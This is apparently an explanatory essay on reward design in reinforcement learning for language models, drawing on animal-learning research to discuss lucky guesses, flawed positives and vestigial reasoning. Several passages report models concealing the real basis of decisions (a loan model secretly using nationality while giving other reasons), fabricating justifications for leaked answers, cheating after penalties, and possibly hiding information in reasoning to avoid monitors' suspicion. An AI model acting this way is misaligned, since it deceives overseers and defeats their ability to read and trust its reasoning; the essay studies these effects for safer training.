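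Smaller or different changes have had mixed results. MacNaul and colleagues report that when Briggs, Dozier and colleagues (2019) improved only the quality of the reward for the alternative, problem behaviour decreased in two of four participants. In Athens and Vollmer (2010), changing a single feature didn't work for three participants, and making the reward for asking better, larger and faster together generally produced the largest reductions. A developer can't combine features like this because a model's reward is a single number that arrives after the rollout is finished, and only its size can change.

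MacNaul and colleagues also recruited their families through flyers, and report that Dominick's pulling and Maggie's screaming weren't dangerous. These children may have been easier to treat than the 1998 inpatients. They also had a lot of practice earning rewards in other ways before treatment began.

### The matching law

Both sets of results make more sense in the light of the matching law, a rule about how animals and people divide their behaviour between options. Reed and Kaplan (2011) trace it to an experiment that Herrnstein published in 1961, in which pigeons could peck either of two keys for food. The share of pecks on each key roughly matched the share of the food that came from it:

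B₁ / (B₁ + B₂) = R₁ / (R₁ + R₂)

B₁ and B₂ are the numbers of responses on the two options, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards received from each. If the left key supplies two thirds of the food, it gets about two thirds of the pecks. Reed and Kaplan apply the same idea to a child's choice between appropriate and problem behaviour. Poling, Edwards and colleagues (2011) note in *The Matching Law* that later experiments found systematic departures from this match.

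The R in the law's formula is the total reward received from an option, which depends on how often the learner chooses it. Using the reward per response instead, with 1 point for a guess and 1.5 for a sound attempt, would wrongly predict that guessing settles at 1/2.5, or 40%. The difference matters a lot when every response is rewarded. It hardly mattered for Herrnstein's pigeons, because food became available on each key only at intervals and extra pecks earned little.

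A child might get the same 20 seconds with a toy for hitting as for asking. If the child hits nine times and asks once, hitting makes up 90% of the behaviour and earns 90% of the reward, so the matching law holds exactly. It would hold just as well if hitting made up 50% or 10% of the behaviour. When two behaviours earn the same reward each time, the law therefore doesn't predict that the mixture will change. This fits the 11 inpatients, except that it doesn't explain why their problem behaviour rose.

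It also fits a detail of Roger's treatment. Once he was clapping regularly, Kelley and colleagues reduced the reward to about one clap in eight, the same rate as for hitting. He kept clapping and hit very little. Equal rates might have sustained a bad habit, but clapping was already his habit by then, so it continued.

Unequal rewards change the prediction. Suppose a model makes 60 guesses and 40 sound attempts, all with correct answers, and earns 1 point per guess and 1.5 per sound attempt. Each method then earns 60 points. Sound attempts make up 40% of the behaviour but earn half of the reward, so the matching law predicts that their share should rise. At 50 of each, sound attempts earn 75 of 125 points, or 60%, so their share should rise again. It stops rising only at 100%. The matching law and the average gradient update agree here in the long run, but the law has no counterpart to the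 baseline, under which guessing can become more common for a while before it declines.

The only other mixture that satisfies the formula is 100% guesses. Guessing then makes up all the behaviour and earns all the reward, however large the bonus for sound reasoning. Gary was close to this point. Using the card would have earned him a reward every time, but he didn't use it, so the better rate didn't affect what he received.

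A reward-only scheme would need the model to produce sound attempts often enough for the bonus to have an effect, and those attempts would need to earn more reward than guesses on average. The second condition can be hard to meet because careful reasoning can also go wrong. Fisher and colleagues recommend choosing a request that takes very little effort, such as touching a card, and rewarding it every time at first. Sound algebra, by contrast, is usually harder for a model than guessing, and one slip can lose it the whole outcome reward.

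Suppose that on a set of problems, guessing gets the right answer 80% of the time, but algebra only 50% because the model makes mistakes. The bonus of 0.5 goes to attempts in which both the steps and the answer are right. The average reward is then 0.8 for a guess and 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 for an attempt at algebra. The developer would need a bonus above 0.6 to give algebra the higher average reward.

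The developer could also use problems whose answers are harder to guess. The answer to the cubic is easy to guess because it is a small whole number. On problems where guesses succeeded only 20% of the time, algebra that succeeded 50% of the time would earn more reward on average, even without a bonus. Guessing would also be much closer to real extinction, since four out of five guesses would earn nothing.

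## Right answers from flawed reasoning

In practice, models often reach the right answer by guessing or through other bad reasoning. Ding and colleagues sampled solutions to competition mathematics problems from three models with between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters, and used another language model to judge them. The judge found an invalid step in 20% to 40% of the solutions with a correct final answer, making these flawed positives.

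Some of these right answers are pure luck. In one problem, Alice chooses a set A of positive integers, and Bob lists every finite set whose largest member is in A. Bob's list has 2,024 sets, and the task is to add up the numbers in A. The right set is {4, 6, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11}, which adds up to 55. A model with 7 billion parameters miscounted Bob's sets, couldn't find any A that fitted, and settled on the numbers from 1 to 10, which also add up to 55.

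Other flaws are less serious. For *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025), Mang, Chen and colleagues had four annotators examine solutions from a 4-billion-parameter model after outcome-only training. The most common flaw, with 34 cases, was a missing check, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. In 15 cases the error had no effect on the answer. In 21 cases the model wrote confused or invalid steps and then suddenly produced the correct expression, which Mang and colleagues call a miracle step. So the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning overstates how often models guess.

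Of these flaws, miracle steps most resemble guessing an answer and justifying it afterwards. To find out where the answers came from, Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers. The correct answer was among them 83% of the time for problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. For the problems that came from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right answer only about 6% of the time. Mang and colleagues suspect that the model memorized answers during its initial training, but acknowledge that the link is only a correlation.

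Stronger models also reach right answers through flawed reasoning. Mang and colleagues picked 32 problems that their small model had solved only with flawed reasoning, and gave them to the leading models of September 2025. Annotators found flaws in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the problems were chosen, and o4-mini left out so many steps that its solutions were hard to assess.

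Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters on questions about images and counted flawed positives, which are rollouts that reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning. Flawed positives made up 8.9% of all rollouts, or roughly 15% of those with a correct final answer. In one case, the model had to count the horses in a photograph. It invented a horse behind a fence and missed a real one, so its answer of four was still correct.

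### How reliable are the judges?

Nobody can check hundreds of thousands of solutions by hand, so most of these figures depend on another language model. Ding and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B the problem, the correct answer and the solution split into numbered paragraphs, and asked it to name the first paragraph with an error. On a test set with known labels, 85% of the solutions it flagged were flawed, and it flagged 91% of the flawed ones. If it is equally accurate on training rollouts, with a similar mix of sound and flawed solutions, false alarms and missed flaws almost cancel out, and a measured share of 30% flawed solutions would mean a true share of about 28%.

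Other judges are too strict. Mang and colleagues compared their judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with human annotators. It missed only 9 of 304 flawed solutions, but it also flagged 93 of 555 sound ones. About a quarter of the solutions it flagged were therefore sound, although they write that it makes very few spurious accusations. A judge like this would also make progress look smaller than it is. If the true share of flawed positives fell from 20% to 10%, the measured share would fall only from about 33% to 25%.

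The information a judge receives also affects how many flaws it catches. Lu and colleagues tested a judge with 32 billion parameters on about 30,000 flawed positives. It rejected 46% with no reference, 50% when it was given the correct answer, and 82% when it was given a full worked solution. The comparison somewhat favours worked solutions, because a judge that had been given them selected the test cases. But people confirmed errors in 95.8% of a sample of 1,000, so a judge given only the final answer probably misses many real flaws.

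*Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) describes a test that needs no judge of the reasoning. The researchers took correct solutions from two models with 30 billion parameters, kept the first 90% of the reasoning, and had the model write the ending again. If the reasoning had already settled the answer, the new ending should usually reach it too. For short solutions it often didn't, which suggests that the model had guessed from inconclusive reasoning. (Some of the short solutions may have been sound, since the last tenth can contain the decisive step.)

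Developers can't detect flawed reasoning behind right answers from the training reward alone. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that when a checker accepts some bad responses, the information available during training is generally not enough to detect them. Developers therefore need separate audits to find these responses.

### Does outcome-only training reduce flawed positives?

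Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba with 7 billion parameters, using only an outcome reward. Its accuracy rose steadily, but throughout training, about 30% of the solutions that reached the correct answer contained flawed reasoning.

If the share of correct answers with flawed reasoning stays constant, these flawed positives become more common as accuracy improves. Suppose the share is 30% and accuracy rises from 20% to 60%. Out of every 100 attempts, flawed positives then go from 6 to 18, sound solutions from 14 to 42, and wrong answers from 80 to 40.

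The constant share is a little surprising. Ding and colleagues also found that flawed positives are much rarer on problems that a model usually solves, so we might expect the share to fall as the model improves. It may stay constant because the model also starts to solve harder problems, where flaws are common, and these could offset a fall in the share on each individual problem. Ding and colleagues instead attribute the constant share to training that rewards flawed and sound solutions equally.

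Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, they argue that an outcome reward favours sound reasoning without checking it, because sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often. This develops the idea, from 2022, that process and outcome rewards mostly agree in mathematics.

In their notation, α is the probability that sound reasoning gives a correct answer, β is the same probability for unsound reasoning, and p is the share of attempts with sound reasoning. They assume that α is greater than β. The average reward is then pα + (1 − p)β. With a large enough group of rollouts, GRPO gives these average advantages, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards:

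A(sound) = (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

A(unsound) = −p(α − β) / σ

The first is positive and the second is negative, so Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes sound reasoning steadily more common.

In the cubic problem, a correct guess had a positive advantage, but guessing can still have a negative advantage on average. Of the attempts, 50% were correct guesses, 20% were sound and 30% were wrong. If all the wrong attempts were failed guesses, guessing accounts for 80% of attempts and succeeds in five out of eight, so β is 0.625, while α is 1. Without the division by σ, sound reasoning has an average advantage of 0.8 × 0.375 = +0.3, and guessing has −0.2 × 0.375 = −0.075. Guessing has a negative average because each lucky guess gets +0.3 but each failed guess gets −0.7. Guessing should therefore decline without any bonus or penalty for reasoning, provided that training raises or lowers the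 probability of lucky and unlucky guesses together.

Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after outcome-only training. A common measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Earlier work had found that the untrained model catches up with the trained one on this measure when k is large, which suggested that training adds little new ability. But lucky guesses can raise pass@k a lot. On the AIME, 1,024 random guesses per problem would answer about 64% of the problems correctly. Wen and colleagues therefore counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct, as judged by an 8-billion-parameter model that checked each solution three times. By this measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems at every k up to 1,024.

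The advantage was less clear on two other, easier sets of mathematics problems, and there was no improvement on a set with many physics questions.

Wen and colleagues also ran the training and tracked what share of correct answers had correct reasoning. That share rose from the first steps on both easy and hard problems. But after 180 steps, when the model answered most easy problems correctly almost every time, a substantial fraction of its solutions still had flawed reasoning. They call the improvement slow and challenging.

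The results of the two training runs conflict less than they seem to. Wen and colleagues' argument implies that sound reasoning becomes more common among all attempts. It does in the example with a constant 30% share, rising from 14 to 42 in every 100. The conflict is over whether sound reasoning also becomes more common among correct answers. Wen and colleagues found that it did in a model with 32 billion parameters, while Ding and colleagues found that it didn't in one with 7 billion. Both used the same collection of training problems but different judges, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the model. No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the constant-share run on a much larger model.

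### When does a flawed habit fade?

The assumption that α is greater than β is almost true by definition, because Wen and colleagues count reasoning as sound only if it is accurate and complete, and such reasoning can hardly produce a wrong answer. An attempt at algebra with one slip counts as unsound, just as a guess does. But the model's options are to try algebra or to guess, and slips are accidental, so the relevant comparison is between how often algebra succeeds, including attempts with slips, and how often guessing succeeds.

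Suppose a model guesses half the time and tries algebra half the time. As in the earlier example, guesses succeed 80% of the time and algebra 50%. Out of 100 attempts, there are 40 correct guesses, 10 wrong guesses, 25 sound solutions and 25 slips. The assumption holds by a wide margin, since α is 1 and β is 40/75, or about 0.53. But the average reward is 0.65, so guessing has an advantage of +0.15 and algebra has −0.15, and training favours guessing.

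Training also discourages algebra slips. If the model learns to avoid them quickly enough, algebra may begin to succeed more often than guessing before the model stops using algebra. A flawed habit fades if it succeeds less often than the method the model would otherwise use, can persist if it succeeds about as often, and grows if it succeeds more often.

*When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) proves that, on problems that require several steps, outcome rewards lead a model to the correct steps if these have a large enough advantage over the alternatives. But a weak model may not reach the right answer often enough even when it takes the correct intermediate steps, and training can then settle on worse steps. This could explain why a small model keeps its flawed habits while a larger one loses some of them.

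When two approaches succeed equally often, the reward doesn't determine which one the model should use. Xu (2025), in *The Policy Cliff*, shows that a tiny change in the rewards can then switch the best policy from one to the other. In practice, which approach the model ends up using depends on its starting habits and chance, and training may respond slowly to a tiny change in the rewards.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They cut off a model's reasoning at different points and checked how likely its final answer already was. If the answer is just as likely at the start as at the end, the model has in effect answered first and justified the answer afterwards. They used outcome rewards to train a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of task. The reasoning came to matter less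 on 19 of them, and by the end of training it had almost no effect on the answer in 18. On the tasks where the reasoning hardly mattered, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the reward gave no incentive to rely on reasoning. Reasoning reliably came to matter more only on tasks where accuracy rose by over 50 percentage points.

The share of correct answers that rest on flawed reasoning also varies with the kind of question. Ding and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with outcome rewards and found flaws in 15.5% of its correct answers on the 2024 AIME and 10.9% on the 2025 AIME. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, the figure was 45.7%. A random guess has a one in four chance of being right on GPQA-Diamond and a one in a thousand chance on the AIME.

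A lucky answer sometimes earns a reward without leading to a habit. Chen, He and Zhao (2026), in *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models*, studied problems that three small models initially solved less than 10% of the time. Depending on the model, 17% to 30% of these problems were sometimes solved during training but were still solved less than 10% of the time at the end. The reasoning behind the correct answers was often incoherent or wrong. Including a correct solution in every update on such a problem didn't help. Updates from these solutions also had little in common with updates from other problems, so whatever worked on one problem probably didn't transfer. With longer training, the models suddenly began solving some of these problems but did worse on separate test problems, which looks more like memorizing answers than learning to reason.

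### A penalty for flawed positives

Ding and colleagues first tried giving flawed positives the same score as wrong answers. The model ended up more accurate than with a plain outcome reward, but it improved more slowly at the start. Based on this result, they think training should suppress flawed positives only once the model can do better.

Their method, FAPO, therefore subtracts a smaller penalty λ:

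R = 1 if the answer is correct and the judge finds no flaw

R = 1 − λ if the answer is correct but the judge finds a flaw

R = −1 if the answer is wrong

With a penalty of λ, training starts to discourage flawed positives when the ratio of sound to wrong attempts exceeds 2/λ − 1, or one to one at the default λ of 1. Once the ratio exceeds 4/λ − 1, or three to one by default, the penalty also increases the standard deviation of the rewards. This makes the advantages of correct solutions smaller, and Ding and colleagues expect this to keep training stable.

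Qwen3-32B was too slow to judge every rollout, so they trained a 4-billion-parameter judge on its labels. A judge that only classifies solutions as flawed or not can guess too, and be right for the wrong reason. They therefore also deducted points based on how far its predicted location of the first error was from the labelled one. The small judge ended up slightly more accurate than Qwen3-32B and added less than 20% to the training time.

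With Qwen2.5-32B, FAPO raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 38.9% to 42.4%, and average accuracy over six tests of mathematics, programming and science from 51.0% to 54.8%. The share of flawed positives fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on the 2024 AIME, from 10.9% to 1.7% on the 2025 AIME, and from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test. The small drop on GPQA-Diamond suggests that a penalty learned on mathematics problems does little to reduce guessing elsewhere.

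Ding and colleagues measured these shares with Qwen3-32B, which had also supplied the labels for the judge used in training. The trained model could therefore have learned to avoid only the flaws that this judge detects. They also checked 20 correct solutions per test by hand and found flaws in 15 of 60 without the penalty and 9 of 60 with it. This also suggests that the penalty reduces flaws, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

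### Partial credit from a rubric

Mang and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with a grade for the whole solution, instead of subtracting from it. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric for each problem. Solutions earn points for choosing a strategy, establishing the necessary properties and drawing the conclusion, whatever valid method they use. A solution that jumps to the answer doesn't get the points for the steps it skips.

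A 4-billion-parameter grader learned to apply these rubrics from examples that Gemini had graded. Its score from 0 to 10, scaled to between 0 and 1, became the reward. Mang and colleagues say this penalizes logical flaws, but the reward is never negative. A flawed solution with the right answer might get 0.4 instead of the 1 an outcome reward would give. In their tests, among solutions with correct answers, 98.2% of those the grader scored 0 were flawed, as were 17.6% of those it scored 10.

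Mang and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-4B-Base for 200 steps, one with the outcome reward and one with the rubric. Given 1,024 attempts per problem, the outcome-trained model produced at least one correct and sound solution for 26.7% of 2024 AIME problems, and the rubric-trained model did so for 62.6%. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50 and missing checks from 232 to 113, but errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118. The researchers attribute the rise to longer solutions, which contain more places for small mistakes.

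The fall in miracle steps may be somewhat overstated, because this count leaves out solutions to which Gemini gave a perfect rubric score, so it misses any flaws that the rubrics can't detect. The difference is smaller in the human annotations. Among the correct answers that people checked, about 38% from the outcome-trained model had flawed reasoning, compared with about 33% from the rubric-trained one. Mang and colleagues collected these annotations to test Gemini as a judge, not to compare the models, and the annotations count a trivial slip the same as a miracle step. Still, the rubric seems to have changed the kinds of flaws more than how often they occur.

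### Is a negative score necessary?

The rubric results suggest that discouraging flawed reasoning doesn't require negative rewards, since flawed solutions became less likely to contain miracle steps without any score below zero. The results of Ding and colleagues also suggest this once we rescale their rewards. They tried several penalties on the 7-billion-parameter model. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards together doesn't affect GRPO, so each penalty is equivalent to giving 0 for a wrong answer, 1 for a flawed positive, and 1 plus a bonus for a sound solution.

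| Reward for sound, flawed, wrong | Equivalent bonus for sound reasoning | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, −1 (outcome reward only) | 0 | 32.1 |
| 1, 1/3, −1 | 0.5 | 34.6 |
| 1, 0, −1 (default) | 1 | 36.8 |
| 1, −1/3, −1 | 2 | 39.6 |

(Ding and colleagues list 1/3 and −1/3 as values of λ, but by their own formula these are the rewards that remain after the penalty.)

Performance improved each time the gap in score between sound and flawed solutions grew. Flawed positives got a negative score only in the last row, but a bonus of 2 with no negative scores would produce the same updates, so the negative sign isn't what helped. The bonus does have to be large, since the 0.5 used in the cubic example gave only about a third of the improvement from a bonus of 2. However, these figures measure performance on problems, and Ding and colleagues don't report how the share of flawed positives changed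 from row to row.

Lu and colleagues went further and gave right answers with flawed reasoning the same reward as wrong answers, which a bonus for sound reasoning can't do. When they gave the judge only the final answer instead of a worked solution, it missed more flaws, and average performance over eight tests fell from 66.7 to 64.7. This suggests that catching flaws helps, but it doesn't show whether removing all of the reward works better than removing part of it.

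The rubric of Mang and colleagues gives no separate reward for the final answer, so a careful solution with one arithmetic slip and a wrong answer may score higher than a lucky guess. A developer who keeps the outcome reward and only adds bonuses can sometimes get the same result by rewarding sound steps even when the answer is wrong. The grader then has to recognise good steps without relying on the final answer, and the model can earn points for steps that never solve the problem.

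## Useless steps that happen to precede success

A correct solution can also contain steps that do nothing. A model might restate the problem twice and promise to be careful before reaching the right answer, even though neither step helped. An outcome reward applies to the whole rollout, so these steps receive the same reward as the algebra. Psychologists call this accidental reinforcement, where a reward makes the preceding behaviour more frequent even though the behaviour didn't cause the reward.

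### Pigeons fed by the clock

The psychologist B. F. Skinner gave the classic demonstration in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948). A clock presented food to hungry, caged pigeons at regular intervals, typically every 15 seconds, whatever they were doing. Six of the eight birds developed distinct habits. One kept turning counter-clockwise, another thrust its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads like pendulums.

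Skinner proposed that a bird repeats whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived. The more often it does this, the more likely it is to be doing it when the next food comes. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), who later tested the idea, describe this process as a positive feedback loop.

One bird had a habit of hopping from its right foot to its left. After the food stopped, it hopped more than 10,000 times before it more or less gave up. It started again when the food came back. After the hopping died out a second time, the bird took up a different habit, walking around the cage, and never hopped again.

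Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded what each pigeon did in every second between feedings. Four birds got free food, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals. Soon after eating, they turned in circles, flapped their wings or did other things that varied from bird to bird. Food rarely came during these activities. All four birds came to peck at the wall near the food opening just before the food arrived.

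The way the pecking developed is the bigger problem for Skinner. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the food opening. Food coincided with this more often than with anything else, so by Skinner's account it should have become the habit. Instead, pecking abruptly replaced it. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, though it hadn't pecked in any earlier session. Staddon and Simmelhag's main explanation is that food makes pigeons peck, so regular feeding makes them peck in anticipation, though they admit this doesn't cover every case.

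Later evidence mostly contradicts Skinner. *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules* (Ingvarsson and Fernandez, 2022) concludes that there is little evidence for accidental reinforcement and that its effects are rare and brief. In one experiment it reviews, 20 students had levers that did not affect their rewards, and only three developed consistent superstitious habits. Therapists also often give children attention or snacks on a timer, regardless of what the children do. Some of these rewards must arrive just after a child has hit someone, yet the treatment generally reduces problem behaviour.

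Skinner didn't change his mind, and in a passage that the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes from *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated the observation many times, often as a lecture demonstration. López-Tolsa and Pellón (2025), in *Dynamic Interactions between Induction and Reinforcement in the Organization of Behavior*, still argue that a behaviour only has to occur close in time to a reward to be reinforced, within limits set by the species and the surroundings. But in one experiment they describe, rats that could get food sooner by licking a water spout licked four times as much as rats that got food at the same moments regardless of what they did. Closeness in time probably has some effect, but much less than a real connection, and the pigeons' natural behaviour explains most of what Skinner saw.

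### What the update does to a useless sentence

*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, an April 2025 LessWrong post, similarly argues that a trained language model may keep writing reasoning it doesn't need, because an outcome reward reinforces all the text in a successful rollout, including text that didn't contribute to the success. The name comes from vestigial organs, which remain in a species after they have lost their use.

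GRPO gives every token in a wrong rollout a negative advantage. Suppose a model writes "let me think carefully" in half of its rollouts, with no effect on the answer. In a group of eight rollouts, four are correct and four contain the phrase. Each correct rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages attached to the phrase add up to +2 if three of the four rollouts containing it are correct, 0 if two are, and −2 if only one is.

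By chance alone, the total is positive in about 24% of such groups, negative in another 24% and zero in the rest. The sentence therefore becomes more or less common at random. Skinner's feedback loop doesn't occur, because a more common sentence appears in more failures as well as more successes.

Skinner fed pigeons at fixed intervals regardless of what they did. Rewarding a GRPO model regardless of its answers would teach it nothing, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, which leaves zero when all the rewards are equal. Without this baseline, the model could settle on an arbitrary habit, much as some runs got stuck in Chung and colleagues' experiments.

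Training can still make useless text more common if the text accompanies success for some other reason. A model might write "this is a standard problem" mainly in rollouts where it is already heading toward a correct answer. Training then reinforces the sentence even though it doesn't help. Other text is useful at first but becomes unnecessary once the model has learned to answer directly. When every answer is correct, the outcome reward no longer changes the model's behavior, so the text stays. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) likewise attributes reasoning made up after the fact to training that rewards correct answers whether or not they depend on the written reasoning.

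### The loan experiment

The main evidence for vestigial reasoning comes from a model that decided on loan applications. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. About half of the applicants were Canadian and about half were American, and the hidden rule was to approve all Canadians and reject all Americans. The model had to write an analysis before its decision.

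The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and then followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, a 65-year-old man spent $1,090 a year more than he earned. The model described this deficit as a minor concern and wrote a case for approval when he was Canadian, but described it as a sign of financial strain and a high risk of default when he was American.

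For *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, Arditi then made the trained model give its decision immediately, without any analysis.

| Condition | Decisions that followed the nationality rule |
|---|---|
| Analysis written as usual | 99.5% |
| No analysis, same instructions as in training | 73.6% |
| No analysis, instructions that ask only for a decision | 81.3% |

The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial because the model can mostly do without it. It attributes the drop in accuracy to the unfamiliar situation, since the model had always written an analysis during training.

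This seems too generous to the theory. Guessing at random would produce mistakes 50% of the time, and the mistake rate rose from one in 200 to about one in five or one in four. If the model either applied the rule or guessed at random, it applied the rule in only 63% of cases under the better condition and 47% under the worse one.

Another test by Arditi and colleagues also suggests that the text mattered. They took 1,200 responses whose analysis didn't mention nationality, switched the applicant's nationality in the prompt, and kept the analysis unchanged. About 85% of the decisions stayed the same, whereas nearly all should have flipped if the analysis had no effect. When the model could add to the analysis before deciding, 75% stayed the same.

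A commenter on the experiment suggested how both results could be true. The model decides based on the nationality, writes an analysis that fits the decision, and then bases its final answer on the analysis because this is easier than going back to a single word in the prompt. On this account, the final answer does depend on the text, but the arguments about deficits and retirement didn't produce the original decision. This is very close to guessing an answer and justifying it afterwards, except that the guess is nearly always right.

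Accidental reinforcement probably produced little of this text. The model mentioned nationality in 42.8% of its responses before training and 43.9% afterwards, usually just when summarizing the application. Like the pigeons, it seems to have mostly kept doing what it already did in that situation.

There were some signs of reinforcement, though, when Arditi and colleagues repeated the training with other hidden rules, based on gender, age, education, occupation or net income. Before training, they checked whether the model was more often right when it openly used the relevant attribute in its reasoning. Where it was, training tended to make the model use the attribute openly more often, and where it was less often right, training tended to reduce that use. The changes were modest, but they fit the idea that training reinforces whatever text accompanies success.

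The experiment also can't show that an outcome reward alone preserves useless reasoning. A correct decision earned up to 2 points, but the model earned up to 0.5 more for putting its reasoning and recommendation in the required format. A rollout that skipped the analysis would have lost some of this format reward, so the developers rewarded the model for including an analysis, regardless of its content.

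A commenter on *Vestigial reasoning in RL* objected that its examples come either from unusual test conditions or from training that wasn't purely outcome-based. In one example, an OpenAI programming model wrote long, pointless attempts at a solution before cheating, but only after training that penalized it for openly planning to cheat. In another, an Anthropic model made up reasons for an answer that had been leaked to it. The post's author replied that, as far as they knew, the Anthropic model had been trained and tested in the same kind of situation, so the objection may not apply to every example.

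### Does strange text do anything?

Some models write reasoning that people can barely read. The style might be an accident, reinforced only because it happened to precede success, but it might also help the model in a way that readers can't see.

Even meaningless text can help in principle, because a model does more computation before answering when it writes more tokens. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes work at New York University in which strings of dots could replace readable reasoning. But it also reports a study of openly available reasoning models in which 30% to 60% of the steps had minimal effect on the answers to mathematics questions. Removing half of the steps barely reduced accuracy. The researchers the magazine interviewed agreed that such findings may not always apply to the newest commercial models.

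It makes sense to check whether training produced strange text before trying to explain it. A researcher writing as Jozdien had found many illegible passages in the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, another forum post, repeated the test with the same code but a different company running the model. In the test, the model attempted 100 difficult science questions three times each, and GPT-4o graded how illegible its reasoning was.

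| | Original company | New company |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

With the new hosting company, no attempt scored above 5 for illegibility. In the original data, 42 of the 60 most illegible attempts had led to wrong answers, and the rest to partly correct ones. The gibberish therefore seems to have come mostly from a badly configured server, not from training.

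Jozdien accepted this but pointed out that illegible reasoning could still help a model somewhat, even if readable reasoning would help more. The result also doesn't explain the odd language of OpenAI's o3. In the post author's experience, o3's reasoning on these questions soon becomes very strange, while R1's stays readable when the model runs properly.

Language mixing in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a sister model of R1, is more clearly an effect of training. DeepSeek trained the model with reinforcement learning without first fine-tuning it on worked examples, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, the training rewarded only accuracy and format. Switching from English to Chinese mid-solution did not lower the reward as long as the answer was right.

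For R1, DeepSeek added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the reasoning that were in the intended language. Every foreign word therefore lowers the reward, just as bad steps did in the scheme of Palandye and colleagues. This reduced language mixing but also slightly reduced performance, which DeepSeek accepted for readability. The mixing didn't disappear entirely, since a press release on Nature Asia still lists it among R1's limitations.

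Performance may have dropped because switching languages had helped the model reason. But the consistency reward could also have lowered accuracy even if switching never helped. When every rollout in a group is wrong, this reward still makes their scores differ, so the model learns to prefer the wrong answers that mix languages least. Some of the training could then go toward language consistency instead of correctness.

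### What a length penalty would change

A developer could try to remove useless text by subtracting a little reward for every token. This would end the random drift described above. If "let me think carefully" lowers the reward by 0.01 and has no effect on the answer, rollouts that contain it receive slightly less reward on average, so training steadily makes the phrase rarer. The effect is strongest on problems that the model always solves, where dividing by the standard deviation magnifies a penalty of 0.01 just as it magnifies a bonus of 0.01.

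*Vestigial reasoning in RL* agrees that a length penalty would probably fix the problem but advises against it. A model limited to fewer tokens may learn to pack more reasoning into each one, in a code that people can't read. The discussion under the post quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, who wants models to babble freely because a model that learns to choose its words carefully might also learn to choose words that avoid suspicion. Lukas Finnveden argues the opposite in that discussion, saying that a longer text has more room for hidden information, even if each word carries very little of it.

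According to the post, useless reasoning also has some value. In the loan experiment, a length penalty would probably have led the model to write no analysis at all. The existing analysis is unreliable, but it may still give clues about what used to influence the model. Another suggestion is to paraphrase each sentence of the reasoning during training, which would make it harder to hide a code in the exact wording. Experiments could determine how much a length penalty encourages such codes, but the discussion cites none that have.

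A length penalty can also favor guessing when a guess takes fewer steps than sound reasoning. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per step, and the cubic problem takes 12 steps to solve soundly but only 4 to guess and justify. The sound attempt then earns 0.4 and the guess earns 0.8. Even with the bonus of 0.5 for sound reasoning, the sound attempt is only 0.1 ahead. The model can also shorten its guesses by leaving out the justification, which removes useless text but increases the reward for guessing.

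## Rewarding steps without penalties: loops and padding

A length penalty encourages a model to write less, while a bonus for every good step encourages it to write more, because a longer solution has room for more bonuses. If nothing is subtracted, the model may learn to collect bonuses instead of solving the problem. Researchers encountered this problem with a simulated bicycle, long before language models.

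### The bicycle that went in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. An untrained program rarely reaches a distant goal by chance, so in their first experiments they rewarded the program for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the half of each circle that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the other half.

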